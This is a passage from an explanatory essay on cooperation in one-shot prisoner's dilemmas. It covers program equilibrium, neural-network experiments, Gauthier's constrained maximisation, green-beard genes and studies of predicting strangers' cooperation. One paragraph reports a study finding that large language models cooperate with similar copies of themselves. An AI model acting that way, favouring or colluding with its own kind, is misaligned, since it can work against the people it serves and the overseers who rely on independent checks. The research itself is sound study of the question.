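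If Ben lowers his threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. His program now cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Ann's cooperates if its error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. Ben expects 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, down from 2. Lowering his threshold reduces his own cooperation twice as fast as Ann's, but he loses three times as much from each of her defections as he gains from each of his own. If he raises his threshold to 1.1, his program still always cooperates but Ann's does so only 90% of the time, and he expects 1.7.

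Setting both thresholds to 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and the same argument works whenever the benefit is at least twice the cost. Larger errors don't prevent this kind of equilibrium as long as they have an upper limit, because the players can raise their thresholds to match. There are also worse equilibria. If both thresholds are 0.5, each program cooperates half the time, and if both are negative, the programs always defect.

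The main theorem of "Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium" applies to all two-player games. If an outcome gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other player can force on them, which is 0 in Ann and Ben's game, then some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure needs only two values, 0 for "similar" and 1 for "different", so one bit of information can sustain every outcome that full access to the source code can.

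But the proof uses a measure designed to suit the outcome. It specifies one program for each player and a measure that is 0 only for that pair. Each program plays its part in the outcome if the measure is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. The programs need very little information because whoever calculates the measure has already compared their texts, as CliqueBot would.

A measure designed in this way could even sustain an outcome in which Ann always cooperates and Ben cooperates only two-thirds of the time, giving her 1 and him about 2.33. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that more natural measures exclude such unequal results in symmetric games where payoffs are sums of separate parts for each player's move, as they are in Ann and Ben's game. The proof requires that the measure treat the players alike, that it never rate two different programs as more similar than two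 copies of the same program, and that a large difference reveal little about the other program. Under these conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff.

The measure must also depend on how the programs decide. Suppose each player instead submits a program with a label from 1 to 100, and the programs can see only each other's labels. Ben can keep the label that Ann's program rewards and submit a program that defects, so in equilibrium both players always defect. Such labels have sometimes sustained some cooperation in simulated evolution, but only because the population keeps changing. A group with a shared label begins to cooperate and grows until defectors with the same label take over. By then, another label may have become a sign of cooperation.

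### Learning to cooperate with similar players

To test whether learning programs would find a cooperative equilibrium, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. Each move was a function that turns ten numbers into three. One function counted as full cooperation and another as full defection, so a network was very unlikely to start cooperating by chance. The networks took turns adjusting to each other, and each could observe a noisy measure of how differently they behaved.

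Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. All 26 pairs that started from random settings ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar opponents is a good policy against an opponent that does the same, but defecting is better against most others. A network therefore gains little by adopting the policy before its opponent does.

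Another 28 pairs went through an earlier training stage, in which each network learned to do well against copies of itself and against randomly generated opponents. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully. They then trained against each other as before and soon unlearned some of that cooperation, but 26 of the pairs still ended with partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The experiment is good evidence that partial cooperation can survive further selfish training, but the first stage helped the networks find it, and they never had to determine whether the similarity measure was reliable.

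*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can also lead large language models to cooperate. It proposes an equilibrium that depends on a similarity score and is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when the score is 0. When the score is close enough to 1, the only equilibrium in a game like Ann and Ben's is full cooperation. Complete similarity is demanding, since both players would need the same underlying model, instructions and surrounding software.

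### Players who might give themselves away

Even without programs or a measure of similarity, players can have a reason to cooperate if they think the other player might detect a plan to defect. Halpern and Pass (2013) call such players translucent in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*. In their example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain and being sued a large loss, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but the decision may leak. A firm that expects its rival to hear of a planned lawsuit and sue in return may prefer not to sue.

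Suppose Ann expects Ben to cooperate. She also thinks that if she decided to defect, he would notice with probability d before making his move, and would then defect too. She gets 2 by cooperating. If she defects, she gets 3 if he doesn't notice and 0 if he does, so she expects 3(1 − d). Defecting doesn't pay if

$$2 \ge 3(1-d), \quad \text{that is, if } d \ge \frac{1}{3}.$$

For other payoffs, the condition is d ≥ c/b. Repeated dealings and reputation have the same threshold, but there the response to a defection comes in a later game, while here Ben responds before the only game is over.

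The less sure Ann is that Ben will cooperate, the higher the chance of detection must be for her to cooperate. Suppose she thinks he has only a 50% chance of cooperating even if he notices nothing. She then expects 0.5 from cooperating and 1.5(1 − d) from defecting, so she should cooperate only if d is at least 2/3. If she puts his chance of cooperating below 1/3, she should defect even if he is certain to notice.

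False alarms also matter. Suppose that when Ann plans to cooperate, Ben wrongly suspects her with probability f and defects. Cooperating then earns her only 3(1 − f) − 1 on average. For her to do at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, the chance that Ben detects a real defection must exceed the chance of a false alarm by at least 1/3. If Ben notices 60% of planned defections but also suspects 40% of cooperators, Ann does better by defecting.

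Halpern and Pass let Ann's belief about Ben's move depend on which move she considers. They ask which choices are possible if each player is rational and believes the others would remain rational whatever that player did. If players may hold any belief about how others would react, they can rule out a choice only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. They then repeat the test with the choices that remain. Ann might get 2 by cooperating and only 0 by defecting, so cooperation isn't ruled out. Defection isn't ruled out either, since it might bring her 3 when cooperation would bring −1, so the theory allows cooperation but doesn't predict it.

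A program equilibrium requires each program to actually have access to the other, but translucency only requires Ann to believe that Ben might notice. If she is wrong, she gives up a payoff of 1 and gets nothing in return, but her choice is still rational given what she believes.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) used this idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Someone tempted to defect may fear that the other player will sense their guilt. They report that this assumption reproduces many patterns in how people play the prisoner's dilemma, public-goods games and two games in which players gain by undercutting each other.

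Translucency is hard to separate from other explanations. In Gächter and colleagues' experiments, people cooperated more when the benefit was about 4 times the cost than when it was about 1.3 times. Translucency predicts this, because the chance of detection needed to deter defection is the cost divided by the benefit (c/b), which is 25% in the first case and 77% in the second. But people who care about the other player would also cooperate more in the first case, because c/b is also the weight they must give the other player's benefit, relative to their own, for cooperation to be worthwhile. The participants were also anonymous and made their choices without seeing each other, so nobody could have noticed a guilty look. If translucency explains their cooperation, they must have carried over a fear of being seen through from everyday life.

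## Why can people not show each other how they will decide?

Levine writes that programs can be fully transparent to one another, while people have only partial access to each other's intentions through tone of voice, body language and facial expression. Ben may see from Ann's face that she is about to defect, but he learns much less from it about how she would treat somebody else, or what she would do if he changed his plans.

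In a program game, each program's transparency has four parts:

1. Its decision rule is a text that the other program can read.
2. The text on show is the text that runs.
3. Nobody can change the text after showing it.
4. The text already contains a response to every program it might meet.

People fall short on all four.

### Asking Ann how she decides

Ann has no text of her decision rule to give Ben. He would have to ask her to describe the rule, and she may not know it. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They credited the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

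Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many then explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

These choices hardly mattered to anyone, and people probably know themselves better when a friendship or a month's pay is at stake. But a roughly accurate description isn't enough for Ben, because a single exception can make it useless. In an example from a discussion of *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Isaac writes an agent that cooperates with every rational agent. Steve copies it and adds one line that makes his agent defect against Isaac's. The two agents behave identically in every other situation, so almost any description of one fits the other.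 Unless Isaac's agent can read the extra line, it gets −1 and Steve's gets 3.

### What a promise leaves open

Ann could also promise to cooperate if Ben does. Her promise resembles FairBot's rule, but it doesn't determine what she does, and someone who plans to defect can make the same promise just as easily. If she can defect without giving Ben any sign beforehand, she has an undetectable deviation, and neither player cooperates in equilibrium.

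Even if Ann makes a sincere promise, she may change her mind before she acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Suppose a day's help lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other farmer's by 3. By tomorrow the first farmer will already have his 3, and helping in return would only lower his payoff by 1. The second farmer foresees this and stays at home today. In Hume's words, "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

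The first farmer would know what his neighbour had done before making his own choice, but that is not enough to make the two cooperate. The second farmer needs to see today how the first will respond tomorrow, and to know that the first won't change his mind overnight. If the second farmer could read a rule that made the first return help for help, and nobody could alter that rule, he would help and both would get 2.

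Odysseus solved this problem by having his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that players in a prisoner's dilemma have no such way to bind themselves. People do keep many promises, but often because breaking them would lead to guilt, gossip or a court penalty, which makes the payoffs different from those in Ann and Ben's game.

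### Responding to each other's responses

If Ann and Ben could both see each other's intentions and adjust to them, their intentions could fit together in more than one way or not at all. Van der Hoek and colleagues' conditional strategies have the same problem.

The game theorist Nigel Howard avoided this by building the game up in levels. At the bottom, Ann and Ben each choose C or D. One level up, Ben chooses a rule for responding to Ann's move, such as imitating it. One level above that, Ann chooses how to respond to Ben's rule. She can cooperate if he imitates her and defect otherwise. If she does this and Ben imitates her, both get 2, and neither can gain by switching. If Ben chose any other rule, Ann would defect and he would get 0 or −1. If Ann defected against an imitator, he would defect too, and she would get 0.

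In Howard's game, the rules specify who responds to whom. Two people who meet have to settle this themselves, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* asks how they would decide which level to play at and who should be the imitator. It also asks why either should expect the other to carry out an intention, even a visible one, if the other would do better by ignoring it. The rules of a program game settle both matters because the players commit to complete programs in advance.

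### Would a brain scan or a genome help?

Suppose Ann let Ben scan her brain. Functional MRI, the usual way to measure brain activity, detects changes in blood flow in blocks of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons. Ben might learn that Ann is leaning towards defection, as he might from her face, but he still wouldn't know how she would respond to a different opponent or whether she was about to change her mind.

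A complete wiring diagram would be more like source code, but nobody has one for a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of a brain, with roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million connections. Even a complete map might not be enough. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, and they still can't use it to predict everything the worm will do. The diagram shows which cells connect but leaves out much of how they affect each other. Ann's brain also changes as she learns, so her map would soon be out of date.

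Ben could read Ann's whole genome and still have little idea what she would do. Her genome is a text about three billion letters long, and it barely changes during her life. It guides the growth of her brain, but her decision also depends on what her brain has learned from decades of experience. In 2008 David Cesarini and colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins in a game in which one player entrusts money to another, and estimated that genetic differences explain only about 10 to 20% of the variation in how people play.

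### Gauthier's argument

The philosopher Gauthier (1986) argued in *Morals by agreement* that people can cooperate with far less information than this. He was replying to the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why anyone should keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. Gauthier thought the Foole should consider what sort of person to be before considering what to do.

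David Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits her most. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else.

Suppose everybody can see everybody else's disposition, and a share s of the population are constrained maximisers. A straightforward maximiser gets 0, because nobody cooperates with her. A constrained maximiser gets 2 when she meets another constrained maximiser and 0 otherwise, so she averages 2s. As long as there are others like her, she has the better disposition.

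Gauthier knew that people aren't transparent in this way, so he also considered translucent people, who can sometimes recognise each other's dispositions. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and cooperates while the other defects. In all other cases both players defect and get 0.

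- A constrained maximiser meets another with probability s and then averages 2p. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − s and then averages −q. Altogether she expects 2sp − (1 − s)q.
- A straightforward maximiser gains only when she fools a constrained one, so she expects 3sq.

The constrained disposition pays if 2sp − (1 − s)q > 3sq. Collecting the terms in q gives 2sp > (1 + 2s)q, and dividing both sides by 2sq gives

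$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{2s}.$$

Here p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits it. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward ones only when p is more than twice q. For example, if p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 0.5 and straightforward ones 0.3. If only a tenth of the population are constrained, they average −0.06 and straightforward ones 0.06, because constrained maximisers now meet many more people who might fool them.

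The model leaves out the case in which Ann recognises Carol as a fellow constrained maximiser but Carol fails to recognise Ann. Ann then cooperates and Carol defects, so Carol exploits her by accident. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) extended the model to allow for accidental exploitation. In Ann and Ben's game, this mistake makes little difference. If each constrained maximiser independently recognises another with probability p, she receives 3 with probability p and loses 1 with probability p, which averages 2p as before. The inequality stays the same, but p is now one person's chance of recognising another.

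The last column of the table assumes that people are equally good at recognising both dispositions, so that q = 1 − p.

| Share of constrained maximisers | p/q must exceed | They must judge correctly more than |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 6 | 86% of the time |
| **25%** | 3 | 75% of the time |
| **50%** | 2 | 67% of the time |
| **75%** | 1.67 | 63% of the time |
| **Nearly everyone** | 1.5 | 60% of the time |

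### Having the disposition and acting on it

Mintoff finds a gap in the argument even if everyone is transparent. When two constrained maximisers meet, each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other. They may still fail to cooperate, because neither may ever get a reason to expect the other to. This is the same tie between mutual cooperation and mutual defection as before.

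One could instead define constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular. Richmond Campbell suggested that they could recognise each other by a readiness to return cooperation when moving second, as Hume's first farmer would have to. Mintoff considers a stricter version, in which the person would definitely return cooperation, and objects that someone may be trustworthy without being trusting. Such a person would repay help but might defect when both players move at once, for fear that the other will cheat. A constrained maximiser who followed the stricter version would have to cooperate with this person even knowing that he was about to defect.

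Programs avoid both problems only because their decision rules are written out as code. CliqueBot can refer to its own kind without circularity by quoting its code. Two FairBots, each of which cooperates if it can prove that the other will, do cooperate, by Löb's theorem. Ann and Ben can't start such a proof because neither has an exact statement of the other's decision rule.

A second problem is that a person may have a disposition and not act on it. Suppose Ben recognises Ann as a constrained maximiser and is going to cooperate. She could still gain 1 by defecting. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka disagreed, borrowing an example from Thomas Schelling in which a small country commits to resisting any invasion by a much larger neighbour. The commitment may be sensible because it deters the neighbour,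 but if the neighbour invades anyway, resisting will only make things worse. David Lewis likewise argued that it can be rational to commit to behaving irrationally.

Mintoff agrees with the critics on this point, although he thinks Gauthier's basic idea is sound and tries to rebuild the argument. The dispute doesn't affect programs, because a program can't reconsider later. Ann can, so Gauthier needs her disposition to be hard to drop as well as easy to see. He gives her a good reason to want such a disposition, but wanting it doesn't ensure that she will keep it.

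The calculation also treats the share s as fixed. Franssen argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor who joins a population of rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, s depends on what they choose. When p/q is 3, the constrained disposition is the better choice if more than a quarter of the population have it. A population in which nobody has it is therefore stable, and so is one in which everybody does, just as with constant defection and tit for tat.

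### Binmore's objection and Danielson's programs

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, rejects the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions. He calls it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy and finds it in Gauthier's book and in the economist Robert Frank's theory of emotional signals. According to Binmore, Charles Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it for much the same reasons as game theorists do now. Binmore also cites newspaper reports of successful deceit as evidence against it.

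Newspapers are a poor guide to q, the rate at which cheats fool constrained maximisers, because they report frauds and ignore the many deals in which nobody cheated. Gauthier's inequality can also hold when deceit is fairly common. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they can fall for almost a third of the cheats they meet and still do better than the cheats, provided they recognise more than two-thirds of their own kind. A bigger problem for Gauthier is that q may rise, because a straightforward maximiser gets a payoff of 3 whenever she passes for a constrained one, which gives her a strong incentive to get better at it.

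Binmore developed another objection in his 1994 book *Playing Fair*. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's choice has no effect on Ben's. If Ben can see her disposition and respond to it, they are playing a different game, and a reason to cooperate in that game isn't thereby a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, and it applies equally to program equilibrium. It refutes anyone who claims to have made cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma itself. But it doesn't show that people never play the other game. Whether they do depends on how well they can read each other.

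In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) sided with Gauthier and answered doubts about such dispositions by programming agents that had them. He entered these agents in tournaments of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants the other to back down, but both do worst if neither does. The agents with moral constraints did better than their amoral competitors.

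The *Stanford Encyclopedia* explains how this worked for the prisoner's dilemma. An agent's program could let other programs read and run it. A constrained maximiser written in the obvious way may run forever against its own copy, as CopyBot does. Danielson found an approximation that cooperates with its own copy and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. He preferred a second agent, the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with an agent that would cooperate in return but would defect against a defector. It does as well as the constrained maximiser against copies of itself and against defectors, and it gets 3 instead of 2 from an unconditional cooperator by defecting.

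The two agents therefore treat these opponents much as FairBot and PrudentBot do, though Danielson's book came out two decades before those programs. The reciprocal cooperator also meets Binmore's 1987 demand that rational behaviour include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents", which LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues quote in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*.

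Danielson's programs are a good answer to the charge that constrained maximisation makes no sense as a decision rule, though they can still get stuck in endless loops against some opponents. They don't resolve Binmore's doubts about people, because Danielson could simply make his agents readable and unable to act against their own code. A tournament between such agents shows what readable players could achieve, but it doesn't provide an estimate of p or q for humans.

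### Green-beard genes

Some organisms do recognise others that share their cooperative rule, though they do not read the rule itself. In 1964 William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carrier a visible tag and makes the carrier recognise and help others with the same tag. Biologists now call these green-beard genes, after the example of a tag that Richard Dawkins later used.

Hamilton's rule explains why such a gene could spread among strangers. If everyone with a green beard has the gene, helping a stranger with a green beard always helps another copy of it. The relatedness r for this gene is therefore 1, twice that of full siblings and well above the threshold of 1/3.

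But the carriers see only the beard, and a mutation could produce an individual with a green beard that never helps anyone. Suppose a share h of the population are genuine green beards, a share f are fakes, and the rest have no beard. Everyone with a beard receives 3h on average. The fakes keep all of it, while the genuine ones lose h + f by helping everyone with a beard and are left with 2h − f, so the fakes always do better. Once there are more than twice as many fakes as genuine green beards, the genuine ones do worse even than individuals without a beard, who get 0.

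This is the main reason biologists expect green-beard genes to be rare. They may also overlook some, because once a green-beard gene spreads to a whole population, no individuals without the tag remain to reveal what it does.

Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported a case in the red fire ant in 1998. In colonies with several queens, every egg-laying queen has one B and one b version of a gene called *Gp-9*. Queens with two copies of B are healthy, but workers, mostly those that carry b, kill them when they begin to reproduce. The workers seem to recognise these queens by a smell that can rub off on other ants. Killing queens that lack b favours b, as helping queens that carry it would. But b can't take over because females with two copies of it tend to die young.

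Fakes are rare in fire ants because the smell and the killing are hard to separate. Later research showed that b lies in a stretch of chromosome with more than 600 genes, which the ants inherit almost as a single block. If these genes were shuffled between generations as usual, there would soon be queens that had the right smell but whose worker daughters didn't kill.

Brewer's yeast has a simpler safeguard. In 2008 Scott Smukalla and colleagues showed that a gene called *FLO1* makes yeast cells produce a sticky surface protein. Cells that produce it clump together, and the clump protects them from alcohol and other toxins. They stick to each other more than to cells without the protein, even when their other genes are very different. Making the protein slows a cell's growth, so a cell might do better without it, but it would also lose most of its ability to stick to the clump. Because the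 same protein is both the tag and the help, it is very hard to fake the tag without providing the help.

Nobody has found a comparable gene for cooperation in humans. A warm smile or an honest manner may go with a willingness to cooperate, but a person can have either and still defect. For Gauthier's argument to work in a population divided equally between the two dispositions, people would have to judge strangers' dispositions correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

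## How well do people predict whether a stranger will cooperate?

The economist Robert Frank argued in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason* that people can often recognise trustworthy strangers because emotions are hard to hide. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells his example of two friends who are thinking of opening a restaurant. One would cook and the other would keep the books, so each could easily cheat the other. They can safely go ahead if both would feel guilty enough about cheating, because guilt would work like a fine for defecting.

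Ann's capacity for guilt helps her find partners only if other people notice it. Frank thought they would, because people can't fully control their faces and voices. As Collins summarises the argument in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, people would stop relying on a signal that everyone could copy, so the signals they do rely on must be hard to fake.

If Frank is right, people who have just met should predict each other's choices better than chance, even when a defector can gain money by seeming friendly.

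### After a conversation about the game

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this prediction skill in 1993. Students talked for half an hour in groups of three, knowing that they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. They could promise to cooperate but were free to break that promise. Each of the 99 players predicted whether the other two in the group would cooperate, which gave 198 predictions.

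By Frank's later account, players cooperated 74% of the time. Of those whom others expected to cooperate, 81% cooperated, and of those whom others expected to defect, 57% defected. About 76% of the predictions were correct. Random guesses that predicted cooperation equally often would have been right about 65% of the time, so the students beat guessing by 11 percentage points. In 2002, Jeannette Brosig found an 8-point advantage among 143 players who had talked in pairs for ten minutes.

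Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, object to this benchmark because anyone who predicted that every player would cooperate would have been right 74% of the time in Frank's experiment. The students' 76% is therefore unimpressive by itself. But the students could distinguish cooperators from defectors to some extent, which someone who always predicts cooperation can't do. Frank's figures imply that the students expected cooperation from about 89% of the cooperators and 60% of the defectors.

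Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, used a measure that avoids the dispute. They divided the odds that a player predicted cooperation when the partner was a cooperator by the odds when the partner was a defector. The result is 1 if players are only guessing. They ran three new studies and reanalysed Brosig's data.

| | Players | Conversation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
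| **Brosig** | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.6 |
| **New study 1** | 60 | 25 minutes, in groups of three or four | 0.9 |
| **New study 2** | 84 | 30 minutes, in groups of three | 2.2 |
| **New study 3** | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or groups of three | 4.0 |

Pooling these with Frank's experiment and one by Lawrence Reed and colleagues gave an odds ratio of 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57). If players recognise cooperators and defectors equally well, this means they are right about 60% of the time, with an interval of 54% to 65%.

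Results varied a lot between studies. Players did best in study 3, where they knew that their partners would learn what they had chosen. Without that study, the pooled ratio falls to 1.99, still above chance. The analysis leaves out players who announced that they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including these players would have raised the accuracy.

### When nobody mentions the game

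Players who can discuss a game beforehand may be judging each other's promises instead of character. To rule this out, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat for ten minutes in groups of three before telling them that each would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the others. After choosing whether to cooperate, the students earned a dollar for every correct guess about what the others had done.

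They guessed correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given 108. Since 66% of the choices were cooperative, they would have earned more by guessing cooperation every time. Students who watched the conversations on video did little better. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to predict the choices got 213 of 411 right, against 207 expected by chance. Those who didn't know got 228 of 409 right, against 210 expected by chance, a difference just short of statistical significance.

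About 87% of the time, players guessed that a partner had treated them the same way they had treated that partner. They seem to have assumed that others would act as they did, but in this experiment that assumption did not help them guess correctly. Manson and colleagues also looked for four gestures that David DeSteno and colleagues had linked to selfish choices in 2012: crossing the arms, leaning back, and touching the hands or the face. Players who made these gestures more often were no more likely to defect.

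This is a problem for Frank's theory. Nobody had a reason to fake anything during the small talk, so honest signs of character should have been easier to read than in his own experiment. One explanation is that players show guilt or sympathy only when thinking about cheating somebody. Another is that the accuracy in the earlier experiments came mainly from what people said about the game. But DeSteno's group found that people predicted each other better after talking face to face than after chatting online, even though they also hadn't known that a game was coming, so the evidence is mixed.

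### Promises on television

Much larger stakes might make lies easier to detect, or give people more reason to lie well. Belot and colleagues used a Dutch game show in which two finalists talk to each other, then each decides whether to share or grab a prize, typically about €1,700. If both share, they split it. If only one grabs, that player takes everything, and if both grab, neither gets anything. Unlike in Ann and Ben's game, a player who expects the other to grab loses nothing by sharing.

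The researchers showed recordings to 169 people in the Netherlands and paid them for accurate estimates of the chance that each player would share. On average, estimates were 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who grabbed. When the researchers converted each estimate to a prediction of "share" or "grab", only 52% were correct. Always predicting "grab" would have been correct 57% of the time, because only 43% of players shared.

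The viewers overlooked much of the information in the players' words.

| | Players | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Volunteered a promise to share** | 45 | 73% |
| **Promised only when the host asked** | 19 | 26% |
| **Made no promise** | 74 | 28% |

A volunteered promise raised the viewers' estimates by only about 5 points, when it should have raised them by almost 50. The viewers also couldn't tell honest volunteered promises from false ones.

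Belot and colleagues report that viewers did recognise lies when the host surprised a player with the question. After the answers, viewers' average estimate rose from 43% to 53% for players who were telling the truth and fell from 56% to 52% for liars. Viewers had trusted the liars more at first, and ended up trusting both groups almost equally. Only five of the 19 players who promised when asked went on to share, so this is weak evidence that viewers can detect lies.

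Even the 7-point difference isn't all due to involuntary signs of emotion. Women were 19 points more likely to share than men, and the viewers expected women to share more. A viewer could have beaten chance knowing only a player's sex and whether they had volunteered a promise.

### Lies in general

Psychologists have tested lie detection far more often than predictions of cooperation. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges. On average, people classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

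Most of these experiments don't test Frank's theory well, because the researchers told people to lie. Someone following instructions has less reason to feel guilty and usually nothing to gain from being believed. But average accuracy for people without special training is also about 54% in Aldert Vrij's 2008 review, which Belot and colleagues cite. And the game-show contestants, who chose freely whether to lie and had a great deal to gain, were no easier to read.

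### Judging a photograph

Several experiments have found that people can predict trustworthiness about 55% of the time from photographs alone, without the words, tone and movement that conversation provides. Some of these experiments used the same set of photographs, and some chose the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately.

*Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) used new photographs of 31 people who had already played a trust game. In this game, one player can send 10 Swiss francs to another. The money triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. A separate group of 131 students looked at the faces and decided whom to trust with real money.

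The students gave a person money more often when the researchers had altered that person's photograph to look more trustworthy. But the decisions of the 56 students who saw unaltered photographs were unrelated to how much the people in them had returned. These students earned an average of 257 francs over 31 rounds, about the same as they could have expected by deciding at random (260) and less than if they had never trusted anyone (310). In a second experiment, 266 students earned money for predicting how much each person had returned. They did no better, whether or not the photographs included hair and clothing.

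Jaeger and colleagues had enough data to detect quite a small effect, and their statistical comparison strongly favoured no accuracy over some accuracy. But all 31 faces came from one group of young people in Zurich. In another 2022 study, Yong Zhi Foo and colleagues pooled the research on faces and found a weak correlation of about 0.14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are. Their measures of trustworthiness included aggression and sexual infidelity, and accuracy was lower for financial dealings. Faces reveal little, if anything, about whether someone will cooperate with a stranger, and people rely on them much more than they should.

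### Is this accurate enough?

When Gauthier's constrained maximisers make up half the population, they do better than cheats only if they trust each other more than twice as often as they trust cheats. Even when they make up nearly all of the population, they must trust each other more than 1.5 times as often as they trust cheats.

In the lie-detection experiments, people believed truths only about 1.15 times as often as lies. In Frank's experiment, players expected cooperation about 1.5 times as often from cooperators as from defectors, but with 74% cooperators, constrained maximisers need a ratio of nearly 1.7 to do as well as cheats. If people trusted each other at these rates, constrained maximisers would have an average payoff of about 1.2 and cheats about 1.3.

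People could improve the ratio by trusting less readily. The table shows the effect, assuming the pooled odds ratio of 2.19 stays the same at every level of caution. Nobody has tested this assumption.

| Chance of trusting a cheat | Chance of trusting a cooperator | Ratio | Constrained maximisers do better if their share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 20% | 2.0 | 52% |
| **20%** | 35% | 1.8 | 65% |
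| **30%** | 48% | 1.6 | 82% |
| **40%** | 59% | 1.5 | never |
| **50%** | 69% | 1.4 | never |

Very cautious people could therefore keep cheats from doing better, but only by turning away about 80% of the people who would have cooperated with them. Sparks and colleagues found that players instead expected too much cooperation. The comparison is rough because the experiments record single choices, while Gauthier's argument is about lasting dispositions. Someone who cooperated once in a laboratory might cheat when more money is involved.

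Modest accuracy is more useful to people who already want to cooperate and only have to choose their partners. Suppose 30% of strangers cooperate and Ann always does. If she deals with everyone, her expected payoff is 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 each time, so she would do better to avoid strangers. If she judges people correctly 60% of the time and deals only with those who seem cooperative, 39% of her partners will cooperate and her expected payoff rises to about 0.17, which makes dealing with strangers worthwhile. A cheat who chose the same partners would still earn 1 more each time, so something other than her judgement, such as guilt or concern for her reputation, has to keep Ann from cheating.

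Ann also has to keep the stakes low. Suppose half of all strangers cooperate, so that 60% of those she trusts will cooperate. She still gains 2 from mutual cooperation, but now loses L if she is cheated. Her expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × L, which is positive only if L is below 3. FairBot can cooperate however large L is, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. No realistic improvement in reading faces would let Ann do the same, because even a 1% chance of being cheated is too high if the possible loss is large enough.

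### Why the signals don't become more reliable

If an honest face reliably attracted cooperation, a cheat with an honest face would do very well. Jaeger and colleagues cite this as a common objection to the idea that faces reveal trustworthiness. Frank replies that real emotion is hard to fake, but Manson and colleagues point out that any mutation that let defectors produce the same signals as easily as cooperators do would spread, just as fake green beards would.

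Frank expected some cheats to survive. In his model, inspecting a stranger carefully takes effort, and people make that effort only when there are enough cheats to justify it. Suppose a cooperator who inspects always finds another cooperator and gets a payoff of 2, minus 0.3 for the effort, or 1.7. If a share s of the population cooperates and she deals with strangers without inspecting them, her expected payoff is 3s − 1. Inspecting is therefore better only while s is below 90%. Above that, cooperators stop inspecting and cheats multiply. Once s drops below 90%, cooperators inspect again, nobody deals with the cheats, and their numbers fall. The population settles at about 90% cooperators even though inspection is perfect.

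Cheats can also get better at deceiving. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race in which natural selection improves both the ability to read others and the ability to manipulate them. The two abilities may improve at the same rate, leaving people about as easy to read as before, or one may improve faster. Manson and colleagues note that such a race could lead to frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation. Accuracy slightly above chance is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with people having no special ability to detect cheats and picking up a few clues from what others say.

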